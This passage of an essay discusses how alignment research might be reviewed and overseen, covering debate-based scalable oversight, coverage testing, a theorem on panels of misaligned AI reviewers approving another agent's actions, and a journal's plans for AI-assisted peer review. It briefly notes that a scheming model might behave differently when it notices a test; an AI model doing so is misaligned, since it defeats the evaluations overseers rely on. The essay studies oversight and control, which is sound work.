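Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. One is to train them on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also becomes good at designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. Nobody can directly check whether the skill has carried over, because that would require judging the hard task.

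The other way is scalable oversight, which usually means breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can handle. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person only has to judge one disputed step. This suits a deductive argument because one false step invalidates it, and OSVerify scores a proof by its worst error for the same reason. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and how to combine them depends on correlations that existing methods don't model. Some parts also still require a fuzzy judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model apply to a much larger one.

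The paper suggests experiments that could measure the problem. Researchers could give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can already answer, or have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. The second would give detection rates for the relevant kind of error, and until someone runs it, it's hard to say how serious the problem is.

### Distrust, coverage and formal theorems

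Readers who know that some AI research is wrong, but not which parts, may simply trust it less than human research. The main problem would then be wasted effort, since a million AI-written papers might influence readers only as much as a few thousand human ones.

Many careful readers will probably discount the evidence this way, which would prevent the most extreme overconfidence. In the example of the ten tests, a reader who allows for a 10% chance of a shared flaw estimates the risk at 2.4%, not one in 700,000. But the reader has to choose the size of the discount. If the chance of a shared flaw is really 50%, the risk is about 11%. Heavy discounting also leaves people close to what they already believed, so developers who were confident before the research began may deploy the model anyway.

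Engineers who test robots and other physical machines use a method that can reduce the part of a safety assessment that cannot be stated formally. They list the situations that matter, then measure how many the tests have covered and whether the machine behaved acceptably in each. For an AI model, five kinds of task, four levels of access to other systems and three levels of supervision give 60 combinations. If the tests cover 45, then 15 remain untested. Deciding whether there has been enough testing becomes partly a matter of counting, and each failure the tests uncover can become a routine check for later models.

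The count covers only the situations that someone thought to list, although engineers have methods for discovering new ones. It doesn't show whether the tests share an assumption, or whether a good score on them is good evidence of alignment. It is least useful for a model that behaves differently when it notices a test, as a scheming model might.

*Asking the Right Question* proposes using Lean for scalable oversight well beyond mathematics, with people checking only the formal statements. It suggests that mathematics could express even the structure of things like love, but concedes that deciding what we want may be the one task people can't delegate.

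Some alignment research already consists of theorems. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the new Alignment Journal, studies panels of AI reviewers that vote on another agent's proposed actions. Each reviewer approves an action only if it serves the reviewer's own goals. Suppose a company cares equally about safety and speed, and its panel has two reviewers, one that cares only about safety and one that cares only about speed. Neither reviewer shares the company's goals, but an action that both approve can't leave the company worse off.

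The paper's theorem gives the exact condition for such a panel to be safe when it tolerates up to k disapprovals. After any k reviewers are removed, the company's utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for it) must equal a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities. The weights cannot be negative, and the sum may include an extra term that is never negative for any possible proposal.

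Lean could check a proof of this theorem, but not whether a real panel meets the condition, because that depends on what the AI reviewers value. The theorem still helps, since it replaces the vague question of whether to trust the panel with the more specific question of whether the reviewers' goals jointly cover the company's. A fuller theory of how AI systems work might narrow more questions this way, and a safety assessment could then rest on fewer experiments. Someone would still have to judge whether the theory describes the model being assessed.

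### What the Alignment Journal gives to AI

The Alignment Journal has had to decide which parts of reviewing to automate. It opened for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). It pays its reviewers and publishes a review summary with every paper. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers behind the Security Institute's argument, sits on its advisory board.

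The Alignment Journal set out its plans for AI earlier in the year. It doesn't intend to stop authors or reviewers from using language models, and its own use of them would look like this:

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| First check of a submission | Points out errors that an editor can confirm | Editors decide whether to reject |
| Finding reviewers | Suggests names, including from neighbouring fields | Editors choose |
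| Review | Writes an additional report | Reviewers write their own reports first |

In the first check, the journal wants AI to find problems that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a neglected standard counterargument. The journal considers language models good at this but still weak at questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. The AAAI-26 pilot gives some support to this view. In written comments, participants' most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

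AI is well suited to suggesting reviewers because a bad suggestion causes an editor almost no trouble. The rule that reviewers finish their own reports before reading the AI's guards against shared errors. Reviewers who read the AI's report first might check only what it covered, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that it was correct. The drawback is that reviewers may learn of a serious problem only after they have written their own reports.

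If the first check proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors before any editor sees them. Authors would then have an AI reviewer to revise against, with the effects described above. The plan limits the danger by letting authors resubmit once they affirm that they have considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems, so they don't have to satisfy the tool. For now, editors expect to reject poor submissions by hand, and the Alignment Journal is unsure how soon they will need automated help.

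In an early announcement, the Alignment Journal said it also hopes to use AI to compare reviewers' comments with what the paper says. A large experiment at the ICLR conference in 2025 suggests that this could work. An AI system privately sent reviewers suggestions about vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time. The journal is also watching a proposal to have AI arbitrate between authors and reviewers, but expects this to work better for disputes about facts than about importance.

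Some researchers would consider these plans too cautious. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Medical editors rated AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria, while human reviewers of 119 articles in another medical journal raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But measures of a review's quality are proxies, because a review can be thorough, clear and helpful and still accept the one assumption that makes a safety claim wrong.

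Human and AI reviewers who assess one paper at a time are not well placed to catch an assumption shared by the ten studies, because each study may deserve to be published. If the journal's review summaries listed the assumptions behind each result, people putting together a safety assessment could at least see which papers share an assumption.
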